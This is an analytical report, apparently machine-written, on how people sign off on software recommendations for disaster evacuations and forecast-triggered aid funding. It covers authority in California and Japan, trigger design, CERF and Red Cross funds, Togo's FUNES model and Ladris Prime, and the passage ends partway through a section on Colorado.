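# Human sign-off on algorithmic recommendations for evacuations and disaster funding

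## What is being decided, and who is entitled to decide it?

Forecasting models and decision-support software now influence decisions about whether to evacuate a threatened area and whether to release money before a forecast disaster arrives. A named person usually approves the software's recommendation before anyone acts. Sign-off is that recorded approval, whether or not the person assessed the recommendation. A person has decision authority if they are entitled to accept, change or refuse a recommendation, can do so in practice, and are answerable for the result. Someone can sign off without having decision authority, and much of the dispute about human oversight of disaster software concerns how often that happens.

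On a night of high wind, a county emergency official may have to decide whether to order an evacuation because of a fire in the hills. A spread model predicts that the fire will reach the edge of a mapped zone within two hours, and her software recommends evacuating that zone. She can approve the order, redraw the zone, or wait for word from the crews. If she waits too long, people drive out through smoke or don't get out. Ordering evacuations too early and too often makes several thousand people lose a night's sleep and may make them less willing to leave next time.

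In the second case, a fund manager at an aid organisation learns that a river model gives a 60% chance of a flood in five days. A plan from the year before sets aside $1 million in cash for households along the river, and the manager has to confirm its release. Aid workers call this anticipatory action, meaning aid that they plan and finance in advance and deliver on a forecast, before the full impact. The forecast threshold that releases the money is called the trigger. *Anticipatory action*, an explainer from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), gives a storm's predicted wind speed and the flow of water upstream of a flood-prone region as examples.

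### Who holds the authority

California leaves most evacuation authority with local government. The CDC summary *California Mass Evacuation Laws* lists the people who may close and evacuate an area after a calamity, including police officers, sheriffs, marshals, Highway Patrol officers, local health officials and supervising full-time lifeguards. Their power comes from section 409.5 of the state's Penal Code, which covers floods, storms, fires, earthquakes, explosions and "other disaster" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). CDC's list does not include emergency managers, so the official in the example would probably have to act through the sheriff or under a county rule.

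California law does not specify who may lift an evacuation order or how long one can last. Once the authorities have proclaimed an emergency, it also gives state and local governments and their employees immunity from civil liability for discretionary action or inaction. An official who signs a bad order, or declines to sign a good one, therefore has little to fear from a damages suit. Holding her accountable for the result would require some means other than civil liability.

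Local rules can add to the confusion over who decides. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), by the consultancy McChrystal Group, examines the Eaton and Palisades fires, which killed 31 people in Los Angeles County in January 2025. It counted 209 evacuation notifications across the two fires, 119 of them orders, and found county policies "unclear and contradictory" about who decides on warnings and orders. Someone presumably approved each notification, but the rules did not settle who had the authority to do so. The review also listed thin staffing and outdated technology as problems, and blamed no single point of failure.

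Japan's statute is much more explicit. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Basic Act on Disaster Management* (1961), the Meteorological Agency sends a warning to the prefectural governor, who passes it to the mayor. The mayor must relay the warning to residents but has discretion over evacuation, and "may" instruct it on finding it particularly necessary to protect life or to stop the disaster from spreading. When travel would put lives at risk, the mayor can instead tell residents to move to high ground, a sturdy building nearby or a room away from the windows.

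Under the Act, police or coast guard officers may give the instruction if the mayor cannot or asks them to, and the governor takes over if the disaster has left the municipality unable to do most of its work. A mayor in doubt may ask the governor or a national agency for advice, which they must give. When the need for evacuation ends, the mayor must announce that at once, a point that California leaves open. Mayors could once also issue a softer recommendation to evacuate. Japan's Cabinet Office explains that a 2021 amendment merged the two into a single instruction to make evacuation smoother and faster.

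For humanitarian funds, by contrast, authority tends to sit in the fund's own rules and contracts, which can leave the person who approves a payout with little to decide. In *Managing basis risks effectively*, a London School of Economics working paper, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) contrast the Start Fund, where a committee of experts agrees each release, with Red Cross and Red Crescent protocols that commit to a trigger in advance. Funds that pass some of their risk to insurers or investors have to set the trigger in advance, because insurers and investors want objective, quantifiable measures that can be written into a contract. A manager who approves a payout under such a contract may be confirming only that a measure reached the agreed threshold.

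### From observation to action

Both decisions come at the end of a chain of estimates.

| Step | Fire zone | Flood forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Wind readings, cameras, crew reports | Rainfall and river gauges |
| Forecast | Where the fire front will be in two hours | Chance of a flood in five days |
| Impact estimate | Homes, roads and residents in its path | Households and crops under water |
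| Recommendation | Evacuate the zone | Trigger met, release the money |
| Sign-off | The official approves | The manager confirms |
| Action | Alerts go out, deputies knock on doors | Cash reaches households |

Much of what people call algorithmic here involves no machine learning. A trigger compares one number with another, and the traditional weather model behind it solves physical equations. Learned models, which extract patterns from past data, have so far been used mainly for the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one operationally since 2025 beside its physics-based model. Learned models can also be used in the impact estimate, where software combines the hazard with data on buildings and people, and in the recommendation. Thompson and Gibbins suggest that AI might be used to produce finer local forecasts for places like small islands and mountains,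 where global averages are a poor guide to forecast quality. They add that finer forecasts need even more local data for testing, and that someone has to invest in collecting it.

Where the sign-off comes in the process matters more than the type of model. An error at the second step carries through the third and fourth and reaches the official as a shaded zone or a met trigger, with no sign that it is wrong. To catch it, she needs information from outside the chain, such as a radio call from a crew, or enough knowledge of the model to distrust it on that kind of terrain.

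### Four ways to be wrong

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. It causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when crews radio that the wind has turned and the fire is moving away, but an official signs the proposed evacuation order anyway because the map still shows red. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when residents phone to report flames on their street, but the official does nothing because her screen shows no alert.

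Forecasters use another pair of terms that are easy to confuse with these. A false alarm is action on a forecast when the forecast event does not happen. A missed event is a harmful event for which no action was triggered. Both terms describe how the action compared with what happened, not whether anyone judged well. If a manager releases money because a sound forecast gives a 60% chance of flooding, and the river does not flood, that is a false alarm even though nobody made a mistake. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the phrase "false alarm" because it makes a normal part of a working system sound like a malfunction.

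A log of signed orders can also obscure the fact that an evacuation order came too late. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports an Associated Press analysis of the Eaton fire in Altadena, which found that orders for some neighbourhoods came long after houses had burned down. The log would still list those neighbourhoods as evacuated. Nothing in the article points to automation bias, since the outside review it cites attributed the delays to scarce resources and outdated policies.

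### When acting is worth it

The cost-loss rule is the standard way to decide how likely a disaster must be before someone should act. Let p be the probability of the flood, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid (excluding damage that would happen anyway). Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Waiting costs L if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is pL. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when pL is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

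Suppose that for the fund manager C is $1 million and L is $5 million. C/L is then one fifth, so the manager should release the money on any forecast above 20%. At 30%, waiting costs $1.5 million on average, against $1 million for acting. At 10%, waiting costs $500,000 on average, so the manager should hold the money. A manager who acts on forecasts just above 20% will see no flood about four times in five, even though acting was the right decision each time.

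The same arithmetic applies to much more cautious triggers. Thompson and Gibbins work through one set at 75%. If the forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, then at most one activation in four is a false alarm. The share can be lower because a forecast that jumps straight to 90% sets off the same trigger and fails only one time in ten. The person signing off can't screen out these false alarms without knowing something that the forecast left out. The false alarm rate also doesn't measure how many floods the trigger misses, which depends on how often floods come after forecasts below 75%.

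Calibration cannot be taken for granted. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish bad luck in a single event from wrong probabilities, which only become visible over many events. Their survey of 28 practitioners and six interviews suggest that organisations do not routinely check how skilful forecasts are for the decisions they are making. The sample is small and, as they acknowledge, not necessarily representative. But if it is anywhere near typical, managers often have no way of knowing whether events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

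The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which suits an insurer with a large portfolio. But a mayor has one town, and lives saved in the next flood do not make up for lives lost in this one. The rule also treats each decision as now or never, whereas officials can usually wait for a better forecast. Waiting has limits, because fast-developing hazards such as cyclones often leave only two or three days to act, and L shrinks as time passes because acting can prevent less of the loss. C is also hard to estimate when false alarms erode public trust, since an order today can then make the next one less effective.

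### The threshold is already a choice

The cost-loss rule can be used in reverse to find the value judgment implied by any threshold. In the fund manager's case, a false alarm wastes $1 million, while a missed flood costs $4 million more than acting would have. A 20% threshold fits those numbers because it implies that one missed flood is as bad as four false alarms. A 75% threshold implies that a missed flood is only a third as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio for evacuating a town. It is less strange for a fund that can pay out only once, because money spent on a false alarm will not be there when the real flood comes. Either way, whoever picked the threshold also set the ratio, perhaps without ever writing it down, long before the manager saw a forecast.

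Sometimes a technician makes the decision by adjusting a setting. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins about recalibrating trigger thresholds until a scheme activated about as often as intended, because the model's estimates of how rare an event was seemed unreliable. This may well have been sensible, but it changed who would get money and when, and it happened outside the sign-off process. Thompson and Gibbins also warn that moving decisions into complicated models "disenfranchises human decision-makers", and that the models may be unable to take responsibility for the result.

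The Japan Meteorological Agency chose how to balance false alarms against missed events when it set the criteria for Japan's new scheme of five warning levels. It announced the criteria in April in *新たな防災気象情報の発表基準等を公表します* (2026), and the scheme began on 29 May. For Level 4 heavy-rain warnings, the agency excluded in advance places where it sees no need to evacuate, such as land outside the mapped flood zones. It now issues a Level 3 landslide warning only when it expects conditions to reach Level 4, which it says greatly reduces false alarms. Some of that reduction may come from a better index, since landslide warnings now all combine soil moisture with rainfall over 60 minutes. But a stricter condition also tends to leave more events without a warning.

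Mayors formally keep their discretion over evacuation instructions. The Cabinet Office guideline presented in *避難情報等について* (2026) is reference material for municipalities working out their own criteria. Inagi City's *New Disaster Prevention Weather Information* (2026) tells residents of the western Tokyo city that its evacuation notices will not always come at the same time as the weather warning of the same level. But the levels are meant to align warnings with evacuation notices, and The Nation, a Bangkok newspaper, reported in May 2026 that a Level 4 warning "will lead municipalities to instruct residents to evacuate". A mayor who disagrees with such a warning can decline to act on it. If the warning criteria exclude a district, however, no Level 4 heavy-rain warning will be issued there, and a mayor who thinks people should leave has to give the instruction without the agency's warning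 as a prompt or justification.

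## How is disaster money released on a forecast, and where does a person still decide?

Aid organisations that pay out on forecasts often decide months in advance which forecast will release the money and what it will buy, whereas a Japanese mayor still has a choice on the night. Anticipation Hub's *Triggers*, an online guide for practitioners, describes some organisations that fix threshold values, others that rely on risk analysis and expert judgement, and some that combine the two. How much a person can still decide on the day depends on the kind of fund.

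*Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* (Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues, 2018) compared more than 25 such schemes for the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank. Parts of it may be out of date, because the field is young and eight years have passed. Its description of the Red Cross model still fits the procedure that the Red Cross federation issued in 2024, and Thompson and Gibbins confirm that the Start Fund still decides by committee. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), may have changed their rules since 2018, so the report's accounts of them are best read as descriptions of how they worked then.

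### Red Cross approval comes before the forecast

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) finances anticipatory action through its Disaster Response Emergency Fund (DREF). To get the money, a National Society such as the Togolese Red Cross writes an early action protocol, which sets the trigger, the actions and the budget in advance. IFRC's *Le traitement des PAP/PAPS* (2024) describes how full and simplified protocols go from draft to activation.

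| Step | Who acts | What they can stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | National Society | Proposes the trigger, actions and budget |
| First review, up to 14 days | IFRC country and regional offices, Validation Committee | Can ask for changes to any part |
| Revision, up to three months | National Society | Answers the comments; IFRC cancels the submission if the Society misses the deadline |
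| Second review, up to 7 days | Validation Committee | Votes to validate, validates with conditions, or asks for more information |
| Allocation | DREF appeal manager | Approves the money |
| Funding agreement | IFRC and National Society | Sign the agreement, after which IFRC transfers the first year's funds |
| Activation | National Society | Notifies IFRC |

Nearly all the power to stop a release lies in the steps above the last row. Reviewers have up to two weeks to comment under their own names, and they can send the protocol back. Wilkinson and colleagues describe expert bodies reviewing the trigger at this stage. Once a forecast reaches the threshold, they write, "no more expert judgment is used" and the funding decision is automatic. The 2024 procedure is consistent with that. Under it, the Society is to notify IFRC of an activation as quickly as possible. The procedure lists no approval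 after the notification, although it leaves the details of activation to separate instructions.

Some of the money is spent even before anyone has a forecast to approve. The first year's funds pay for stock and preparation, so tarpaulins may already be in a warehouse when a forecast arrives.

The reviewers therefore choose a rule, without a particular flood in mind. On the day, the Society's staff may know that a road has washed out or that one river gauge has read too high since spring, but under the automatic model they have no formal way to withhold the money for those reasons. They still have some influence, because someone has to notice that the forecast has reached the threshold, and the Society can amend a simplified protocol after approval, for which IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol Operations Update* provides a template.

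The early approval is a real decision only if reviewers can see the analysis behind the trigger. A trigger based on a probabilistic forecast needs a danger level and a probability, and someone has to justify both. In a Red Cross scheme in Peru, for example, the danger level could be rainfall in the highest 10% of past events, and the trigger a 40% chance of it, or four times the normal likelihood. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the reasons for choosing particular values were not readily apparent in most of the schemes they reviewed. They also could not tell whether designers had worked out how often a trigger would produce false alarms and missed events, even though the Red Cross's own manual covered this. A reviewer who receives a threshold without that analysis can check little beyond whether the form is complete.

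People can also exercise some judgement after the trigger. Wilkinson and colleagues mention schemes that can halt their activities before the large costs fall due if later forecasts drop below the threshold. This works best when the early steps are cheap and useful anyway, such as servicing weather gauges or updating emergency plans. Cash aid is harder to halt because recipients will probably have spent the money by the time the forecast improves.

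### Cross-checks and committees

FAO, as Wilkinson and colleagues described it in 2018, let a forecast start the process but had people check it before acting. Staff asked national and regional experts and FAO's local offices whether the trigger matched conditions on the ground, what was realistic there, and how reliable the forecasting system was. Any of those conversations could presumably stop or change a release. This kind of check suits drought, FAO's usual concern in these schemes, much better than it would suit a flash flood, because a drought takes months to do its worst damage and a week of phone calls does little harm.

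The World Food Programme (WFP) has used both predefined triggers and staff judgement. Its FoodSECuRE programme used climate triggers to release money from a central pool for contingency plans that WFP had already written. In September 2015, WFP released funding in Zimbabwe on a forecast of high drought risk, months before the main humanitarian effects arrived in mid-2016. During the same El Niño, WFP also analysed how the event was affecting the countries where it bought food and gave aid, and used the analysis to decide what to buy before prices rose. No threshold determined those purchases, so someone at WFP had to read the analysis and decide.

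The Start Fund leaves the most decisions to people. It belongs to the Start Network, a membership body of aid organisations, and Wilkinson and colleagues found no automation in its procedure. After receiving an alert, the network collects information from international forecasting centres, its members' monitoring, outside analysts and a technical advisory group. It then decides whether to act, which projects to fund and how much to give them. The process is meant to take less than 72 hours from alert to funded plan.

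That gives people at the Start Fund far more to decide than a Red Cross official has at activation, because even the amount is undecided. It can also take too long for some hazards. A committee that uses its full 72 hours could fund a plan after a cyclone has arrived. Uncertainty about Hurricane Irma's path delayed the network's action in 2017. Several of the practitioners whom Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed still stressed the value of human judgement in following a crisis and choosing a response. They were often running the schemes themselves, so their confidence in their own judgement is weak evidence that it was good.

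### How the UN's emergency fund commits money

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the UN's pooled fund for crises, and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, manages it. Some of its money goes to forecast-based plans called anticipatory action frameworks. Each one combines a trigger, agreed activities, money set aside to pay for them, and a plan for learning from the result. According to CERF (2025), the fund had paid out $147 million under such plans in 15 countries since 2020, and by 15 November 2025 it had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries.

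A framework starts with a request from the UN's Resident and Humanitarian Coordinator, its senior humanitarian official in the country, who can prevent a framework by never asking for one. OCHA then weighs several considerations, including how exposed people are, whether a workable trigger is possible, and how much CERF can afford. OCHA's data unit, the Centre for Humanitarian Data, analyses past events, assesses the available forecasts and designs the trigger. It also describes itself as a translator between model builders and humanitarian decision makers, a role that gives it a good deal of influence over what those decision makers believe they are approving.

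The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, is the last to endorse the framework, usually for an initial two years. The Coordinator can refuse, or let the framework lapse at the end of that period, but the money is committed while the endorsement lasts. CERF contrasts this with its traditional funding, which it calls "reactive and largely discretionary".

CERF designs frameworks for shocks that happen about once in three to five years. If the chance is the same every year and one year does not affect the next, a one-in-five framework has a 36% chance of paying out at least once in two years, and a one-in-three framework has a 56% chance. When the Coordinator endorses a $4 million framework, they therefore accept a roughly even or slightly lower chance of spending that money within two years, on a date that depends on the weather. An official can weigh that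 risk properly, and CERF's finances are a reason to do so. CERF projected its 2025 income at about $410 million, the lowest in a decade, while its forecast-based commitments had grown from around $48 million in 2020. Each new framework ties up money that CERF might need if many triggers are met in the same year.

The $147 million that CERF counts as released on pre-agreed triggers includes $15 million, about a tenth, that went out with some looser form of approval. CERF gave this money to South Sudan in 2022 on the basis of flood forecasts, under what it calls a "semi-formal" arrangement.

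### Four minutes in Cuba

In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa crossed the Caribbean and tested two of these frameworks within three days of each other. On 24 October the forecast met the thresholds in Cuba's framework, which was active within four minutes, according to CERF. The framework released $4 million to five UN agencies for food, tents, water tanks, medical supplies and other help for 170,000 people. Melissa reached Cuba on 29 October as a Category 3 hurricane.

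CERF does not say who approved the release during those four minutes, or whether anyone had to. If someone did, they could have compared the forecast with the threshold, checked that the framework was still valid and the money unspent, and sent the instruction. With care, they could also have caught a clerical error, such as a speed in knots entered as kilometres per hour. Four minutes is too short to call a forecaster in Havana and discuss their doubts, compare a second model, or ask the agencies whether they could get supplies to the east of the island.

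OCHA's data unit was watching the storm for the Cuban and Haitian frameworks. The Haitian framework had paid out on 21 October, and on 23 October the unit flagged that Melissa would be historic for Jamaica. An official who had followed the forecasts all week might have needed only a few minutes to confirm what she already believed. But CERF's account doesn't show that such an official existed, or that she could have said no.

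CERF also didn't need to act so quickly. Landfall came five days after the activation, so an hour for discussion and objections would have used less than 1% of the time available. The process took four minutes because the threshold, recipients and budget had been agreed beforehand, leaving very little to discuss. The hurricane did hit Cuba, so the trigger was right on this occasion, but we can't infer from that whether the approval would have stopped a wrong one.

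The triggers in Haiti's framework use the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecast and a rainfall forecast from the University of California, Santa Barbara. CERF describes the track forecast as "confirmed by Haiti's Hydro-Meteorological Unit", which is outside the UN. On 21 October, days before Hurricane Melissa began to intensify rapidly, CERF released $4 million for warnings, cash, evacuation support and shelter in southern Haiti.

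A national agency's confirmation could be a real check, since Haitian forecasters may know which valleys flood first and which gauges to distrust. CERF's description is too brief to tell how much the unit's confirmation adds. It adds information that the trigger lacks if staff compare the American track forecast with local observations, but not if they only confirm what that forecast says. Its value also depends on whether their disagreement would have held the money back, or whether they had merely agreed to the data source when the framework was written. In either case, the unit confirms only the forecast, not whether $4 million is the right response, which the framework has already settled.

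National agencies have different roles in other countries. In Guatemala, the government's own meteorological institute supplies the official forecasts and historical data used in the thresholds for drought money. Nigeria's framework, which paid out $5 million in September 2025, used thresholds for the Benue River in an international model, the Global Flood Awareness System. The Nigerian government helped develop the framework, but CERF does not mention any national confirmation when the money was released.

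Jamaica, hit by the same hurricane, had no CERF framework, so funding was discretionary. The data unit's warning on 23 October put Jamaica on a watchlist. Melissa struck on 28 October as a Category 5 storm, the strongest ever recorded on the island, and CERF then fast-tracked $4 million in response to the damage. CERF estimates that the early warning brought that allocation forward by several days. Discretionary money can also go out before a disaster. In May 2025 CERF funded preparations in South Sudan ahead of the July to September rains, after the data unit predicted the heaviest flooding since 2000 in areas that had flooded before. There was no threshold to trigger the funding, so someone had to read the forecast and decide it was worth acting on.

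### FUNES, a learned flood model in Togo

Most of the triggers above compare a conventional forecast with a fixed number. In Togo, the Red Cross and its partners built a machine-learning model called FUNES and persuaded the government to accept its forecast as a trigger. FUNES drew a lot of attention around 2017, including an innovation award, but it is harder to establish what happened afterwards.

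The Mono River runs through southern Togo and along part of the border with Benin. The Nangbéto hydropower dam holds back some of its water, but after very heavy rain the operators have to release a great deal at once. In 2009 the German and Togolese Red Cross set up a warning system with three-coloured poles along the river that residents could read themselves. In 2010 a major flood followed an overspill, and international relief money took 34 days to reach the Togolese Red Cross. PreventionWeb's *How can the hydropower sector and the Red Cross work together* traces the idea for FUNES to that delay.

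The dam's operators collected rainfall figures every day but had no model that turned rain into river flow, and conventional forecasts for the area were not reliable enough to justify spending money. FUNES was meant to fill this gap. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Hydropower and humanitarian sectors joining forces to combat flood risk* (2017) explains that volunteers collected rainfall data upstream of the dam and a "self-learning algorithm" then estimated the risk of an overspill. *World Bank Projects*, a summary by the software firm Aquaveo, describes the output as the flow of water arriving at the dam. The World Bank's *From algorithms to virtual reality, innovations help reduce disaster risks* suggested that the method could work in places with only a few years of records, but a model trained on such short records may have had data on very few large floods.

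The scheme then turned the forecast into a message. *The Togo Red Cross Experience* (Suarez, 2018), a set of slides by one of the scheme's designers, shows an automated text giving the time and place of a likely flood, linked to actions the Red Cross had agreed in advance, such as providing shelter and water. In the example, the village of Louis-Condji has a "more than 55% chance of flood".

*The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) to support Early Action*, an August 2023 case study from the Global Disaster Preparedness Center, lists alert levels for the river that include the same 55%. The villages fall into groups by risk, and the percentages appear to be FUNES's estimates of the chance of flooding.

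| Level | Village percentages | Lake level at the dam | Expected flow (m³ per second) | River markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, very low | All under 55% | Under 141 m | Under 400 | Yellow |
| D, low | Group 1 at 55–85%, the rest under 55% | Over 141 m | Over 400 | Yellow/red |
| C, medium | Group 1 over 85%, the rest under 55% | Over 143 m | Over 600 | Yellow/red |
| B, high | Group 1 over 85%, group 2 at 55–85%, the rest under 55% | 143.5 m (to be confirmed) | Over 800 | Red |
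| A, very high | Groups 1 and 2 over 85%, group 3 under 55% | Over 144 m | Over 1,000 | Red |

This is a better design for a human check than a bare probability, because a Red Cross officer who sees Level B on her phone can get the lake level from the dam and the colour on the pole from a volunteer, and neither comes from the model. But the list doesn't specify what to do when the readings point to different levels. If FUNES gives group 1 a 90% chance while the lake stands at 142 metres, somebody has to choose between Level C and Level D. One of the lake levels was also still awaiting confirmation in 2023.

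Togo's government consented through its national platform for disaster risk reduction, which agreed to accept the FUNES forecast as a trigger for mobilising resources. Like the Emergency Relief Coordinator's endorsement, this agreement was a single decision that covered all future forecasts.

#### What happened in 2016 and 2017

The first use came in 2016. According to PreventionWeb, unusual rainfall that September triggered a FUNES warning, money followed quickly, and the Red Cross sent out radio messages, water purification kits and plastic wallets for documents before the flood arrived. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Togolese Red Cross launches water-purification drive after FbF ‘trigger’ alert from dam* (2017) seems to describe the same operation, but it credits coordination between the Red Cross and the dam operators, who made it possible to hand out water purification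 tablets a week before the flood. Both accounts may be right, but they don't show whether the model or the dam's alert did more to start the work.

In August 2017 the dam operators clearly played a large part. The Climate Centre reported that they told the Red Cross and the government every day how much water they were releasing, and that the trigger alert came from the dam. The Red Cross then gave just under 2,000 households 30 purification tablets each, enough for 600 litres of drinking water. It held a second distribution two weeks later. PreventionWeb's *Second forecast-based humanitarian distribution by Togo Red Cross in West Africa monsoon* attributes the whole sequence to both the operators' alerts and FUNES.

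The same article describes a daily conference call in which the Red Cross learned the lake's volume, its inflow and the operators' planned releases. Staff also followed water levels in about 30 villages and planned the second distribution with Togo's civil protection agency. Several people could therefore have slowed, redirected or stopped the aid, whatever an automated text recommended. The aid reached some families only after the flood. Just over 100 households from one village had already left their homes and were camping on raised roads when the Red Cross brought them tarpaulins and mosquito nets.

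The operators who supplied the warning also decided when to open the gates, so they partly controlled how much water would reach the villages. Someone at the Red Cross who wanted to question a FUNES alert would have learned more by asking about the next day's planned releases than by studying the algorithm.

The World Bank called the 2016 test of FUNES successful, but it had supported the model's development, and Suarez co-wrote the article. He is also the main source for PreventionWeb's account of what happened in 2016. Neither article reports how many floods the model predicted, how many it missed or how many of its alarms were false. The single success in September 2016 is encouraging, but a mediocre model could have had the same success in a wet year.

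#### Whether it is still running

Togo tried forecast-based financing before IFRC opened a dedicated funding window, but it still had no formal flood protocol by August 2023, according to the Global Disaster Preparedness Center. A consultant had drafted an early action protocol for floods in 2018, but the project paying for the work ended before anyone finalised it. The Togolese Red Cross planned to revise the draft and submit it to IFRC. Until IFRC approved a protocol, a FUNES alert could not automatically release money under the DREF procedure, regardless of the percentage in the alert.

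It is also unclear whether anyone used the model during the floods of October 2022. The case study, published ten months later, does not mention the floods. It describes FUNES in the present tense as "embedded into operations" at the dam, but the sentence is nearly identical to the World Bank's wording from 2017, so it is poor evidence that the system was still working in 2023. According to the case study, the only viable triggers so far were based on the dam's water levels, read together with the river gauges.

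Other projects have carried out more recent flood work in Togo. CREWS's *Togo* describes a $2.4 million programme, which ran from 2019 to September 2025, to strengthen the national weather, water and civil protection services. WMO's *Burkina Faso and Togo* describes training in flood forecasting in Lomé in June 2025. IFRC (2026) reports that in 2025 the Togolese Red Cross set up community early action committees and trained on a cash platform, so that payments can reach households once a warning trigger is met. Togo First's *Southern Togo Holds Flood Response Drills to Strengthen Community Resilience* (2025) reports that the Red Cross and the civil protection agency held drills that autumn with about 20 communities, including some on the lower Mono, to test the warning systems and local crisis committees. The drills revealed gaps in coordination between the organisations involved, which a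 more accurate river model would not have closed.

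## How does software shape an evacuation order before an official signs it?

Evacuation software usually combines a map of zones, a forecast of where the fire or flood will go, and an estimate of how long people need to drive out. It uses these to recommend which zones to evacuate and in what order. The list changes during the emergency, and an official may have only minutes to approve it, whereas a disaster fund can set its threshold for releasing money months before a flood. Before the official sees the list, planners and software designers have already drawn the zone boundaries and decided which actions the software can recommend and how much of the uncertainty it shows.

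### From a map to a ranked list

Planners draw evacuation zones in advance, often along roads and ridges that residents know, and give each one a code. The US company Genasys calls zones the "cornerstone" of the platform it sells to emergency services (*All Hazards Initial Attack*, 2024). With a shared code, a fire captain and a sheriff's deputy can be sure they mean the same streets, and staff can prepare alerts ahead of time. Genasys claims its system cuts the time between recognising an incident and notifying the public by 90%.

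A zone boundary that usually works can be wrong for a particular fire. If the flames threaten only the canyon at a zone's northern end, ordering out the whole zone puts hundreds of extra cars on the road that the canyon's residents need. Genasys also advertises tools for preparing alerts to more targeted areas, so an official may be able to draw a smaller area. But she first has to notice that the ready-made zone is a bad fit, and drawing a new one takes time.

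A spread model then estimates when the fire will reach each part of the map, using the wind, the slope and the amount of dry vegetation. A single run gives one arrival time for each place. Modellers can repeat the run with slightly different winds to get a range, which may be wide because embers can start new fires well ahead of the main front. The display's designer must choose whether to show the official that range or a single line on the map, which is easier to read in the middle of the night.

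The traffic simulation estimates the clearance time, which is how long a zone takes to empty. The simplest calculation divides the number of cars by the number the exit road can carry in an hour, then adds the time people need to pack and leave. Better simulations also include junctions and queues from neighbouring zones. One platform can hold the fire simulation, the traffic model and the zones, according to Genasys' *AI's Impact on After Action Reporting for Emergency Leaders*.

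Subtracting the clearance time from the fire's arrival time gives the slack, which is how long the official can wait before an order comes too late. A simple program would rank the zone with the least slack first. In this invented example, everyone leaves as soon as the order arrives.

| Zone | Cars | Road capacity per hour | Clearance time | Fire expected in | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,200 | 600 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
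| East | 900 | 900 | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| South | 400 | 800 | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The program recommends North, then East, then South. But suppose the spread model gives a range of 2.5 to 3.5 hours for North and 1 to 4 hours for East, where embers might cross a ridge. In the worst case, North still has half an hour of slack and East has none. A cautious official would probably order East out first, or both zones together if they don't share a road. But if her screen shows only the ranking, she has no reason to suspect that East's second place depends on a guess about embers.

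A ranked list of zones can also leave out alternatives to an evacuation order. The official might prefer to send people to a school with a wide car park, close a road to incoming traffic, or issue a warning now and decide on the order 20 minutes later. She might also want people to shelter indoors, which Japanese mayors can instruct them to do. If the software's designers included only evacuation orders, she has to think of the alternatives herself when she has the least time.

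### Ladris Prime

On 23 July 2026 Ladris Technologies, a San Francisco company, announced Prime, which it describes as an "autonomous decision-support system" (Ladris, 2026). Prime uses live incident data to continuously calculate a recommended sequence of evacuation orders for incident commanders, the officers in charge of an emergency response. It relies on another Ladris service, IncidentChain, to connect the tools that detect a fire, forecast its spread and plan the response.

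Ladris says that an incident commander reviews and issues every action Prime recommends, and that Prime does not act on its own or contact field units directly. The word "autonomous" therefore seems to apply only to the calculation, which runs without anyone asking for it.

All of this comes from the company, and its announcement includes no test results. The table lists some of the company's claims alongside the information an outsider would need to judge them.

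| What Ladris claims | What would help an outsider check it |
|---|---|
| A commander reviews and issues every order | How long commanders spend on each decision, and how often they change or refuse a recommendation |
| Prime calculates the sequence from live data | How often it ranks a threatened zone too low, or a safe one too high |
| The sequence updates as conditions change | A log of which version the commander saw and approved |
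| Current tools are "simply not good enough" | A comparison with the orders that experienced commanders give without Prime |

The announcement contains none of the information in the right-hand column. Ladris also doesn't explain in it how Prime ranks zones, whether it shows a range of arrival times, or whether it can recommend anything besides evacuation. The figure of nearly 100 agencies in eight states refers to Ladris's customers in general. Prime is used by what the company calls a select group of government partners.

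Those partners are using Prime while Ladris is still adjusting it. The company plans to refine the models using live incidents and partners' feedback, finish calibrating them over the 2026–2027 fire season, and offer Prime more widely for the 2027 season. Some testing on real fires is probably unavoidable, because a simulation can't reproduce everything that happens in a real fire. During this testing, a commander's refusals are especially valuable, because Ladris will learn little about where the ranking is wrong if partners approve whatever appears at the top.

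Commanders may also have too little time to review a recommendation carefully. In arguing for its product, Ladris points out that they issue orders under extreme duress and that conditions "can sometimes change in seconds", so they may have only seconds for review. Suppose Prime lists ten zones and recalculates once a minute. A commander who wanted to check them all before the list changed would have six seconds for each. In that time she could spot an order for the wrong town, but not a road closure missing from the traffic model. In practice she would probably check only the first two or three zones carefully.

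An official may have to refuse the same recommendation more than once. A crew might radio that the fire has stopped at a ridge, and the commander might then reject the order for the zone behind it. Unless she can enter what the crew told her, the next calculation could put that zone back at the top of the list, and she would have to keep refusing it or accept it. Ladris's announcement doesn't cover what happens to the list after a refusal.

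IncidentChain connects detection to forecast and tactics, so if the sensors misplaced a fire, the forecast and the order would agree with each other but both be based on the wrong location. A commander who learns of the mistake from a crew also needs the authority to act on it. In Ladris's announcement, the incident commander gives evacuation orders, but in California a fire officer running an incident may still need the sheriff's agreement. A recommendation could then wait while the two agencies discuss it, even after reaching the person nominally in charge.

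### The objection from Pikes Peak

Ladris's older planning software met some resistance in Colorado more than a year before Prime. In May 2025, officials around Colorado Springs were using it to help write a new wildfire evacuation plan. According to KRDO's *Some residents concerned over use of AI*, the software simulates evacuations using road maps, traffic patterns and local population data, and accounts for fast-moving fires such as the Marshall Fire near Boulder. Staff at the Pikes Peak Regional Office of Emergency Management then looked for bottlenecks and adjusted the plan.

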